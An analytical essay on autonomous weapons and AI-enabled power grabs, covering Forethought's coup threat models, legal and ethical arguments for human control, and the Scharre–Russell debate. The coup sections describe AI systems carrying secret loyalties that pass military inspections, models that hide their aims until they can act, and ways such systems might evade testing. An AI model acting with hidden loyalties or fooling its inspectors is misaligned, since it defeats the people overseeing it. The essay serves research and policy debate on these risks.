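Amodei nevertheless does not want democracies to give these weapons up. He says they have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan. But he adds in a footnote that most of the weapons used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous, so the war there is weaker evidence than his claim suggests. It has mainly shown the value of drones with pilots, and a leader who relies on those still needs people to fly them.

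His general rule is that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda break this rule outright. He finds it harder to say whether autonomous weapons do. He asks for great caution, no rush to use them without safeguards, and perhaps direct oversight by branches of government other than the executive. He suggests that certain offensive uses should count as crimes against humanity.

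The rule is difficult to apply to weapons because drones that can stop an invading army can probably also surround a parliament. Whether they make a democracy more like its adversaries depends on who can give them orders, and Amodei says little about how that should work.

### Three risk factors

Forethought's report examines in more detail how one person might come to control an automated army. It uses "coup" broadly, to include a president who removes the checks on his own power as well as officers or company heads who seize the state.

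The report assumes AI far more advanced than anything available when it came out in April 2025. The systems it describes surpass the best human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, hacking and other skills useful for taking power. They also control robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. The researchers note broad disagreement about whether and when AI will surpass human experts, but say many people in the field think it plausible within five or ten years.

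Such AI would introduce three risk factors. One is *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems openly obey one leader or a few. In a hypothetical example, a government hurriedly buys AI-controlled robots during a confrontation with a rival power. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

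A system with a *secret loyalty* appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The researchers consider the head of a leading AI company the most likely beneficiary, because AI systems loyal to that person could pass the loyalty on to the systems they help to design. They cite laboratory demonstrations of models that hide their aims until they can act on them. But they wrote that such deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult.

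*Exclusive access* means that a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. This would matter even if no government or army had handed its work over to machines, whereas singular and secret loyalty are dangerous mainly once such institutions use the AI systems.

The three can reinforce one another. For example, a president with exclusive access to a highly capable AI adviser might use it to work out how to get loyal systems into the army.

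### Four military routes to a coup

Forethought describes four ways in which someone might use military AI to take power.

| Route | Who might use it | Main risk factor | Must the army already be automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | A head of state or senior officer | Singular loyalty | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Someone outside the chain of command, such as the head of an AI company | Secret loyalty | Yes |
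| Hacking | Anyone with far better hacking abilities than the defenders | Exclusive access | Yes |
| Secret private build-up | A head of state, an officer or the head of a dominant AI company | Exclusive access | No |

A flawed command structure would give too much weight to one person's orders. In 2025, military AI was designed only to follow instructions, and its human operators were responsible for staying within the law. If machines replace those operators, somebody has to decide whether the machines should judge orders themselves, and an army may be reluctant to buy weapons that sometimes refuse orders. The head of state, who formally commands the armed forces, also has a respectable reason to demand obedience.

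In the *secret loyalty* route, the weapons pass the army's inspections but later follow someone else's orders. The researchers think this is most likely if one company is so far ahead that it supplies most of the military's AI and no one else can check it. In the *hacking* route, an intruder would disable some of the army's systems and take over others. A fault shared by most of the army's weapons could give the intruder control of the army.

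These three routes would be of little use to a plotter unless the army had already automated much of its fighting. It would not need to have automated all of it, because on Forethought's reading of past coups, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power.

A *secret private build-up* does not require that condition. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so someone would notice and stop it. With AI to design the weapons and robots to make them, the researchers argue, a small group could build a force quickly and without workers who might report it. That force could then defeat the state's army even if the army consisted entirely of human soldiers. However, this route requires the most advanced technology, because its machines must do the work of a whole arms industry as well as that of soldiers.

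The assumption of superhuman AI therefore matters much less to the first route than to the others. A president whose robots openly obey him can do without a brilliant strategist or hacker, but he needs weapons that can do most of what soldiers do in a coup, such as guarding and searching buildings and arresting people. An armed drone can threaten a minister but cannot easily arrest one. Forethought avoids this problem by assuming robots that replace soldiers completely, while Amodei, who writes mostly about drones, does not discuss it.

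The researchers also apply the argument to the period after a coup. A new ruler normally has to keep allies satisfied and the economy running, which gives some power to those allies and to workers who could strike. If AI could replace both groups as well, the ruler could ignore strikes and then discard the allies. The researchers also think non-military AI could help someone seize power, for instance by improving their political strategy or helping them mislead officers about who was winning.

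### Objections to the argument

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025), Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on the risks of advanced AI, asked Davidson why other people would not use powerful AI to stop the plotters. Davidson answered that the plotters would have an advantage. If they had exclusive access to the best AI, their opponents' AI would be worse. If they relied instead on AI loyal only to them, their opponents' AI might be just as good and could recommend resistance, but the opponents could not install it in the army's robots, because the government controls those.

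They also discussed whether an army loyal to the president would be illegal in the United States. Davidson thought it would clearly violate the spirit of the Constitution, which divides control of the military. But the text does not address robot armies, and he was not confident that a literal reading would forbid one. If he is right, a president could pursue the first route in public and defend each step as lawful, whereas a company with secretly loyal weapons would have to fear discovery for years.

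Arms manufacturers already own plenty of weapons, but neither man could think of one that had used them to stage a coup. Davidson gave two reasons. The weapons need soldiers, whom the armed forces have trained to respect the law, and an army buys from several suppliers, who would all have to conspire. He expects autonomous weapons to remove the first obstacle, which follows directly if they need no crew. He thinks the second could weaken if no more than three companies end up with the most powerful AI, but this is a forecast about an industry and could easily be wrong.

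One of Filan's objections was that a company able to build a secretly loyal AI should be afraid of it, because an AI that can deceive an army on the company's behalf might also be deceiving the company. He imagined an executive who was 95 per cent sure of the AI's loyalty, and thought a one-in-twenty chance of handing power to a machine was too great a risk for someone with a comfortable life.

Davidson was not convinced, because the company could train the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping more sophisticated tests of its own that the AI had not been trained to pass. A company that had already decided to release the system would also have accepted some risk of this kind, and he doubted that making the AI loyal to the company would raise it much. But he conceded that a plotter would want to get the AI into the military faster than its competitors did, and that a company worried about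 losing control would hesitate to do that. The objection offers little reassurance about leaders who do not have that worry.

Davidson had doubts about the company route. He expects an automated army to consist of hundreds of specialised systems that control different equipment and interact in complicated ways, rather than identical robots running one program. He said it might be very hard to keep all these systems secretly under one group's control. Military reviewers, who already worry about foreign spies, might notice the attempt. He called the one-for-one replacement of soldiers by robots a simplification meant to convey how far automation might go. These difficulties apply less to a head of state, who can demand obedience openly, but setting up even an open chain of command over hundreds of systems would take many people.

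Another criticism is that the discussion gives drones too much importance. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the American president and the Chinese general secretary already have the easiest means of seizing permanent power. Its writer thinks a company could hardly assemble a private force without the government noticing and intervening, and would do better to win over existing institutions. This counts against Forethought's fourth route. Forethought would reply that AI and robots make such a project much faster and remove the human witnesses, but nobody has shown that a large factory could escape notice just because no people work in it.

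The essay also challenges step 2 of the argument. Its writer argues that a senior leader seizing power needs potential opponents to stay passive, but rarely needs most people to do anything. A careful leader makes each move ambiguous enough that passivity seems sensible. On this account, a general may never receive an order plain enough to refuse. Soldiers' refusal would then be a weaker check than Amodei and Forethought suppose, and removing it would change less.

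The LessWrong essay also treats an automated army as dangerous, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Its writer expects a leader who has consolidated power by quasi-legal means to be well placed to command AI-enabled forces as they arrive, and thinks those forces could make his position permanent. In China, where the formal limits on the leader are already weak, he would mainly need to replace enough subordinates with AI systems that obey more reliably. In Forethought's first three routes, a leader or plotter uses an automated army to take power, whereas here the leader already has most of the power and the army makes it very hard for anyone to take it back.

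## The view that a human being must decide to kill

The main organisations that want a treaty on autonomous weapons object that no person decides on each killing. Their objection did not start from fears about small groups or ambitious leaders, and they would hold it even if a well-run army owned only one such weapon. Their reasons concern law, responsibility and dignity. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* gives all three as grounds for keeping weapons under human control. But the arguments have different premises, so a weapon that avoids one objection may still face another.

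### The argument from law

This argument concerns two rules of international humanitarian law: distinction, and proportionality, which weighs the expected civilian harm against the expected military advantage. It usually runs:

1. Applying these rules takes judgement about the particular circumstances.
2. Machines lack that judgement.
3. A weapon that picks its own targets will therefore sometimes attack unlawfully, and its user cannot tell when.

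The ICRC supports the second step with cases in which similar behaviour has different legal meanings. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps legal protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts. A soldier putting down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because France and Belgium regard it as surrender but the United States and Canada as an offer to talk.

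Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are easier to identify as lawful targets because they are military by nature and remain so. But a lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while it is carrying them, and a weapon that attacks such lorries may hit similar ones full of fleeing civilians.

Proportionality is harder still, because people disagree about the right answer. *Killer Robots*, a 2013 paper by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, says that nobody can explain how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies. Legal scholars and governments even disagree about what should count as harm and what should count as advantage.

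The most serious objection is that step 2 depends on what technology can do, and that improves. Step 2 also holds machines to a standard that frightened or angry soldiers often fail to meet, which is why the roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could spare civilians. In 2011 Britain's defence ministry wrote that an aircraft firing based on its own sensors would be "entirely legal" if its software assessed the legal principles properly. It expected the necessary artificial intelligence in "less than 15 years", that is, by 2026.

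Another version of the legal argument avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on what machines can do. The law places its duties on people, such as "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 36 (2016) argues that a machine programmed to fire at certain heat patterns is carrying out a process, not applying the law, however well it performs, and that a commander has to judge whether using that process is lawful. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, draws a stricter conclusion from the rights to life and due process. He argues for a duty never to let a machine begin using lethal force unless a human has found that force legitimate "in each and every case", and he would apply the duty to police, border guards and prisons as well as armies.

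One can reply that a person always decides, because somebody launches the weapon. The ICRC accepts that the launch is a human decision, but requires the user to be able to judge beforehand that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The user can do this only if the area is small, the period is short and the type of target is narrow. The ICRC's argument therefore leads to tight limits on autonomous weapons, and only Asaro's stricter duty would require a person to judge each use of force.

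### The argument from responsibility

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of this argument. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the AI does it.

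His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If no one can, he says, we treat our enemies like vermin. He then considers who could be held responsible.

The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, it will make choices they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the commanding officer is more plausible, since we hold officers responsible when artillery shells go astray, but Sparrow thinks this becomes unfair once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The machine can't be blamed either, because blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment requires something that can suffer. He concludes that using such weapons would wrong either the people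 they kill or the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to be outside their commander's control but too young to be fully responsible. The comparison gives his argument less support than it seems to, because most people readily blame a commander who sends children to fight, both for sending them and for the killings that follow.

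According to Reason's *Killer Robots*, two critics of this view, the law professors Duncan Hollis and Peter Margulies, argue that states and commanders could answer for what their autonomous weapons do, just as they already answer for crimes by their forces. An officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do can still decide not to release it. The ICRC likens using a weapon whose effects nobody can predict to "blind firing", which is already illegal.

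That leaves a narrower gap than Sparrow describes. It covers cases where a weapon passed its tests and an officer had good reason to trust it, but it commits an atrocity anyway. Sparrow allows for accidents in war, so he has to show that such deaths would be typical of these weapons, and in 2007 he could only predict that they would be.

He also concedes that existing autonomous weapons are similar enough to artillery that the officer can be held responsible for them. His argument concerns machines that act for reasons of their own. A cheap drone that attacks anything shaped like a person has none, and whoever launched it into a crowd would be to blame. The argument from responsibility is therefore weakest against the simple weapons that worry Russell.

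Sparrow thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would solve the problem for a while. He expected armies to drop the requirement eventually, because battles would become too fast for human approval and enemies would attack the communications link. He also saw a version of the problem even where a person makes the final decision. If a pilot fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, and the computer is wrong, it is not clear how far the pilot is responsible.

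### The argument from dignity

The dignity argument is that letting a machine decide to kill someone wrongs that person, even if the person was a lawful target and a soldier would have fired at the same moment. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of a life and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2022) also objects to replacing human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful executions, wrote that "death by algorithm" treats people like pests.

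The argument needs two premises. The first is that whoever takes a life must at least be able to understand its value. The second is that when an autonomous weapon kills, the machine decides, and no one with that ability has considered the victim.

In *Autonomous weapon systems: a threat to human dignity?* (2018), Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, challenges the argument that autonomous weapons violate human dignity. She argues that if dignity comes from our ability to make our own choices, every weapon that kills us violates it, and autonomous weapons are no worse than missiles in this respect. If dignity means that humans have a higher rank than other things, a machine might violate it by killing us, but then so would a wild animal or a virus, which she finds implausible. She would drop the word from the debate until its users agree on what it means.

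A supporter could rightly reply that a rifleman has at least looked at the person he shoots, but gunners who shell a trench have not looked at anyone in it. The supporter could then condemn ordinary artillery too, which few campaigners wish to do, or say that it is enough to have considered the soldiers in the trench as a group. But a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against the same trench has also considered them as a group. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, similarly argues that there is no real line between autonomous weapons and accepted ones.

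Sharkey (2018), who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that other weapons also compromise dignity and advises campaigners not to rely on the dignity argument alone. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons also harm the people who do the killing, because authorising routine, technical violence erodes their moral restraint. That would distinguish these weapons from a soldier's rifle, but the claim is psychological, and drone pilots or bomber crews might be affected in the same way.

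#### The Martens clause

Dignity might also have a legal basis in the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the 1899 peace conference in The Hague. Where no treaty rule applies, the clause still protects people under the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". The Geneva Conventions of 1949 repeat it. If most people find killing by machine abhorrent, campaigners can argue that the law already counts against it.

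There is some evidence of public opposition to autonomous weapons. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) reports that 55 per cent of 1,000 Americans surveyed that year opposed them, nearly 40 per cent of them strongly, and that serving troops were the most opposed. But one survey in one country is weak evidence of humanity's conscience, and opinion may change once people believe that the weapons protect their own soldiers. The Martens clause also provides no way to measure public conscience, and leaves unclear whether public conscience can outlaw a weapon that breaks no other rule. The ICRC's own legal paper leaves the clause aside and relies on the rules about attacks.

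### Where "meaningful human control" came from

In March 2013 a British minister assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 welcomed this but wanted to know what counted as control, since the defence ministry's own doctrine seemed to permit attacks that no person had approved. Article 36 asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", a phrase it had coined.

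That November the organisation presented the phrase to diplomats at the CCW and gave the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information. This person is in the loop, but nobody would say he controls the weapon.

Over the next few years Article 36 worked out what control would require. People planning an attack need to know what they want to achieve, what the weapon will recognise as a target, and what else is in the area. The weapon has to be predictable and reliable, and its users have to understand how it works. Someone must make a judgement close enough to the attack that the information is still accurate, and may need to be able to stop the weapon if it operates for long. The commander must answer for the result, and so must the people who built the weapon and supplied the information.

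Limits on area and time matter because they determine how much anyone can know about what a weapon will attack. One of Article 36's examples is an artillery shell that searches the ground below it for the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine and attacks the first match. A tractor or a school bus might also match. A commander can know whether there is a school bus in the search area if the area is small and the shell arrives soon after she last checked it, but not if the weapon searches a whole district for a day.

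Critics complain that "meaningful" is vague. Article 36 replies that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague, and that the word marks something governments still have to negotiate. A more practical difficulty is that people soon began to leave off "over individual attacks", as UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* pointed out. Without those words, a general who can recall a fleet of drones might claim to have meaningful control of it, even if he knows nothing about any particular strike. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines meaningful human control as control over selecting and attacking targets, which is much more demanding.

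#### What the Red Cross and Stop Killer Robots want

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons. The rules would prohibit weapons whose effects a user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain, and weapons that target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians are present. The rules would also limit how long these weapons operate, over what area and how many times they strike. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. Where that is not feasible, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

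Stop Killer Robots asks for much the same. According to A News, it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. Neither organisation's proposals would require a person to approve every strike, so a weapon could still find and destroy a tank by itself and kill the crew.

### Three cases

A warship's missile defence, such as the Phalanx gun, selects and fires at targets faster than a sailor could approve each shot. The three arguments give little reason to object to it. An incoming missile is military by nature, the gun protects a small area around the ship, and a supervisor can stop it. The captain who switched it on can be held responsible for what it does. Destroying a missile violates no one's dignity, although the gun could hit an aircraft by mistake. So even people who say that a human being must decide to kill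 can accept a weapon that fires without human approval, provided that it is unlikely to kill anyone.

Suppose a commander releases a weapon over desert that she knows contains only enemy forces. If it targets tanks, the legal argument is fairly weak, because no civilians are at risk and a tank does not become a civilian object halfway through the attack. If it targets soldiers, the absence of civilians is not enough to make the attack lawful, because the law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and there were no civilians in Sparrow's bombed column either. The commander can be held responsible for releasing the weapon as long as she knew how it would treat people who surrender.

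It is hard to see how dignity alone could justify the ICRC's position, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people but only restrict those that target objects such as tanks. On the dignity argument, a weapon that hunts soldiers is wrong even in an empty desert, because a soldier has as much dignity as a civilian. But four people inside a tank have dignity too, and attacking the tank because of its heat signature involves even less consideration of them. The ICRC can explain the difference in legal terms, because a tank's status is more stable than a person's.

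The hardest case is a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. Suppose that soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in every hundred attacks and the machine kills four. The legal argument might then favour the machine, because attackers who have a choice of means must use the one that minimises civilian harm. The ICRC points out that this duty may oblige them to use a human-controlled weapon instead of an autonomous one, but with these figures it could require the autonomous one. Jakob Kellenberger, then the ICRC's president, acknowledged in 2011 that a robot might behave "far more cautiously" than a human being, though he doubted whether anyone could program one to obey the law reliably.

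However, an average error rate can be misleading. Soldiers' mistakes have many causes, while a machine's might all be of one kind, such as killing people with walking sticks or people who surrender in a way its makers had not thought of. A commander who knew this could not justify sending the machine where such people were likely to be, whatever its overall record.

Sparrow would want to know who is responsible for the four deaths. If nobody is, that is a real loss, but six more people are alive, and only someone with a very strong view of responsibility would prefer ten deaths with someone to blame. Those who appeal to dignity instead can hold that some ways of killing are wrong even when they save lives, as many people think torture is, but they too should say openly that more civilians may die as a result.

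### If the machine never made a mistake

A machine with perfect accuracy would never mistake a farmer for a soldier or miss a surrender.

The legal argument would lose most of its force if machines could recognise people and things correctly, because distinction largely depends on doing so. Proportionality would still require a human decision. Even if a machine knew exactly how many civilians an attack would kill, somebody would have to decide whether the military gain justified those deaths, and that question has no correct answer. A commander could decide before the launch if the limits on the attack were tight enough.

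The argument from responsibility would hardly apply to a weapon that only ever attacked the targets its commander intended. Sparrow's problem arises when a weapon does something for which no human can fairly be blamed, and here the commander would have no reason to deny responsibility for the result.

The dignity argument would be unaffected, since it does not depend on errors. So would a related argument by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* summarises and rejects this argument. Better engineering cannot answer these arguments, but philosophers dispute their premises the most.

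### How much force one person may command

Under these arguments, each attack must be lawful, someone must answer for it, and a human being must have considered the victim. One person can meet these requirements for a great many attacks, so none of the arguments limits how much force one person may command.

The law applies to each attack separately, so a thousand lawful attacks are as lawful as one. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons aimed at people could, especially in swarms, break the rule against leaving no survivors, because they would go on striking soldiers already wounded or surrendering. This objection rests on the weapons' failure to recognise surrender, and it would not apply to a swarm of any size that could recognise it. The ICRC also proposes a cap on the number of strikes, which is meant to keep the results foreseeable. A commander who could foresee the results might still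 release many more weapons, each within its cap.

The argument from responsibility may even favour concentrating power, because blame is clearest when one identifiable person gave every order. A dictator who personally commanded a drone army would solve Sparrow's problem, because he would be responsible for everything the army did, even if nobody could put him on trial.

Meaningful human control comes closest to a limit, because careful judgement takes time. In the earlier example, one person approved a thousand attacks at ten seconds each. If a proper judgement took half an hour instead (also an invented figure), the same attacks would need 500 hours of work, or about sixty-three people working one eight-hour shift. Some of those people might refuse, so a strict standard of control would restore part of the check that autonomy removes.

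This is only a side effect, and a leader could get round it by spreading the attacks over several weeks and approving them all himself. He could also define each attack more broadly, since Article 36 accepts that a single attack may include several targets. The group worries that autonomous weapons will stretch the meaning of "an attack" until one decision covers what would once have needed many, but it does not say how large an attack may be.

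The rules also have gaps when a leader uses force against his own population, because clearing a square of protesters is usually a police matter, which international humanitarian law does not cover. Asaro's duty would apply there too, but a loyal officer could meet its requirement for a human decision by considering and approving each death. The killings might still be murder under other laws, but those laws offer little protection if the leader controls the courts.

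If leaders obeyed it, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do more, because it would take away the most useful weapon for a massacre or a crackdown. But it would still allow a force in which one person approved every attack and software did the rest.

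## The view that the fear is exaggerated and that armed forces need autonomy

Paul Scharre, who disputed *Slaughterbots* in 2017, has doubts about autonomous weapons himself. He served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on such weapons, and now directs research at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), he said that weapons with no human control over targeting would probably not make war better. But he thought the film misjudged how governments and terrorists behave. He also takes seriously the military reasons for wanting autonomy, though someone could accept those reasons and still fear what the film depicts.

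### Four assumptions in the film

In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Scharre called the film effective propaganda but a failure as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion piece that takes his side, quotes the four assumptions he objected to:

- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones to use as weapons of mass destruction.
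- No effective defence against them exists.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre judged these questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful". Russell replied in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark, all of the Future of Life Institute. Scharre answered them in February, and he and Russell were still arguing in the press a year later.

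Russell and his co-authors, quoted in the blog post *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), pointed out that factories were already producing the Switchblade, a small drone designed to kill people. This shows that governments will make such drones in quantity, but an operator normally chooses the Switchblade's target, and armies buy it to fight other armies. Three years after the film, a commenter on the forum post *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* wrote that nobody seemed to be publicly developing drones like the ones it showed. He took this as a sign that they were not so easy to make, or not so useful.

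Well into the war in Ukraine, Scharre told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that tens of thousands of drones were in use at the front, though they did not coordinate with one another. Drones are therefore being mass-produced, but not for the purpose that Scharre doubted. This is less reassuring about small groups than about governments, because a group that bought or stole such drones would have its own purpose for them.

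**Defences.** Scharre replied that every military technology has a countermeasure and that the American government was already working on several against small drones. He also told Breaking Defense, which interviewed both men for its 2019 article *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, that people have more incentive to invest in countermeasures as the threat grows.

But this incentive only works once people have noticed the threat. The reporter suggested that a mass drone attack might succeed only once, like the hijackings of 11 September 2001, but that first attack would still have victims. Defences also have to be in the right place. The film's victims included students, and no government protects every university as it protects a military base. Scharre has since said that the drones in Ukraine are rather hard to defend against, though he was talking about soldiers at the front and did not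 withdraw his earlier argument.

Scharre expected governments to be able to keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, but he conceded that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, just as nothing stops them from driving cars into crowds. He concluded that a ban would not solve this problem, because people who make weapons at home to commit murder will not obey a treaty. He also doubted that a ban would necessarily cover the drones in the film, since they select their targets fairly precisely.

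Russell granted the point about home-made weapons. He told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible, but that the barrier to a large threat was mass production. He argued that a treaty would stop governments and companies from producing swarms openly, and that inspectors like those who enforce the chemical weapons ban might detect secret factories. Without a treaty, he said, swarms could become as easy to get as assault rifles.

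The two men agree that a ban would not prevent small home-made attacks, but disagree about whether it would prevent large ones. Russell had said that an attacker with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, so his fear applies to home-made weapons only if people can make them by the thousand. But the ban he proposes requires the main manufacturing countries to sign the treaty and submit to inspection.

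Russell and his co-authors called it an "inescapable logical consequence of autonomy" that a few people could launch an essentially unlimited number of weapons. But autonomy removes only the need for pilots. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that it would let one person launch a hundred drones with a general instruction, and eventually control an almost unlimited number, but that someone would still have to manufacture, transport and maintain them. He was describing armies, which have people for these jobs, whereas terrorist cells mostly do not.

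The film's defenders ended up making a more cautious claim than the film did. They found it "plausible" that autonomous weapons "can become" scalable weapons of mass destruction. Scharre's February reply, on the CNAS website, noted that the two sides agreed on what was technologically feasible. He thought their differences had as much to do with politics, sociology and how institutions react to technology as with engineering. If he is right, evidence about how well governments guard weapons, or how many people terrorist groups can organise, would do more to settle the argument than building a better drone.

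More recently, Scharre has come somewhat closer to Russell's view of who gains from the technology. He told 80,000 Hours that cheap drones and easily copied software help less capable armed forces and smaller groups more than stronger ones, and that AI seems to "democratise violence". He is concerned about drone swarms and wants international rules for them, but is much more frightened of biological weapons designed with AI and of attacks on computer networks.

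### Whether bans work

Russell and his co-authors also wrote that history contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive. Scharre had studied past attempts to restrict weapons, going back to ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows. He told Conn, the host of the 2018 podcast, that there were enough successes and failures for either side to cite. Bans on landmines, cluster munitions, blinding lasers and biological weapons have largely succeeded, although few bans are universally obeyed. Attempts to ban the crossbow failed, as did twentieth-century attempts to restrict submarine warfare and aerial bombing.

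He argues that a ban is more likely to last if the line is clear, if the weapon seems horrible compared with its military value, and if few countries have to agree. Whether the ban is legally binding matters less. His best example comes from the Second World War. The European powers held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but did not use it against each other on the battlefield. Germany and Britain also tried at first not to bomb each other's cities, until a German aircraft strayed off course and hit central London. Churchill had Berlin bombed in return, and Hitler announced the Blitz. The limit on bombing was easier to break by accident than a rule against all gas, because it allowed bombs and restricted only their targets, so one navigation error could breach it.

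A general ban on autonomous weapons does badly by these standards. Governments dispute the definition, armed forces want the weapons, and many countries can make them. A narrower ban might do better. Russell told Breaking Defense that he was "not too worried" about swarms of autonomous tanks, since there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city than with $9 million tanks.

In late 2019 he joined a small group of supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons at Tegmark's house in Boston. Russell later recounted that they considered a minimum size for autonomous weapons, a compromise that would have ruled out small ones meant to kill people but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams.

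Russell thought such an agreement would be better than nothing, but he feared that it would establish the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would keep pushing against the limit, and that a black market would appear. A minimum size is the sort of clear line that Scharre recommends. But armies would probably give up more by accepting one now than in 2019, because the war in Ukraine has made small drones much more valuable to them.

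### Why armed forces want autonomy

#### Jamming

A remote pilot loses control of a drone if the enemy jams the radio link. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says autonomy could remove the two limits on remote-controlled weapons, which are jamming and the need for human operators. American military researchers were already working on the problem a decade ago. Russell described a programme for teams of aircraft that could carry out every step of a strike when jamming prevented contact with a human commander.

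In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile for attacking Soviet ships beyond the horizon. Its target would have moved by the time it arrived, so the missile flew a search pattern and attacked the ship it found. Scharre said on the 2018 podcast that the navy never used it and eventually withdrew it. Officers feared that it would hit the wrong ship, or find nothing and waste an expensive missile. A drone that finds nothing can return to base, and Scharre thought this might make armed forces more willing to send autonomous drones into areas where they expect jamming.

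Jamming is not always a reason for full autonomy. If a pilot can choose the target before losing the link, terminal guidance can finish the attack. A drone needs to select its own target only if the link fails before anyone has found one, or if the target disappears and the drone has to look for another.

#### Speed

The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* notes that automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun can react to missiles and mortar shells that arrive too quickly for a person to approve each shot. Scharre says that armed forces have seldom used the automatic modes of such systems in combat, and mentions accidents in 2003 when Patriot air defence systems hit friendly forces. But he expects future attacks to involve thousands of drones and missiles at once, which he thinks would more or less force defenders to automate.

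This is probably the strongest part of the military case, because a defender who waits for approval may not survive. But it mainly supports using machines to shoot down other machines, since an army attacking a trench or a village usually has more choice about when to strike.

#### Numbers

A country with a small population cannot field as many soldiers as a larger one. Scharre uses a round figure of 10,000 drones at the front in Ukraine, which take about 10,000 people to fly. If each person could launch 100 drones, 100 people would be enough. Pilots are scarce and need training, whereas software costs almost nothing to copy once written. Ukraine's success at sea shows how much cheap machines can do for a weaker country. Scharre says Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats and used them to sink or damage Russian warships worth hundreds of millions.

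Autonomous drones need fewer people to operate them, which is a reason for a country resisting invasion to buy them. The same fact underlies Russell's scalability argument and gives everyone else reason to worry about who might have them.

Scharre also expects swarms to change how armies organise themselves. Armies have squads, companies and battalions because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. Software could coordinate 10,000 drones directly. That would make an army faster but also remove many of the junior officers who now pass orders down and might object to them.

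#### Opponents who do not hold back

*Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War* (Scharre, 2018) quotes Robert Work, then the second-ranking official at the Pentagon, who asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its rivals used "Terminators" that made decisions faster than people, even if the decisions were bad. Scharre said on the 2018 podcast that American officials often say they intend to keep a human in the loop, but add that other countries may force them to change. He thinks countries have armed forces because they don't trust one another, so a promise of restraint means little without a way to check it.

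Scharre himself gives reasons to think the pressure is weaker than this suggests. The serving and former Chinese officers he has met sound rather like American ones, wary of the machines' mistakes and anxious to keep control, though people in Washington have told him that China will automate readily because its rulers distrust their own people. He also rejects the phrase "arms race", citing a Bloomberg estimate that AI accounted for about 1 per cent of American defence spending. But an army that automates because it wrongly believes its rival has done so may lead the rival to automate too.

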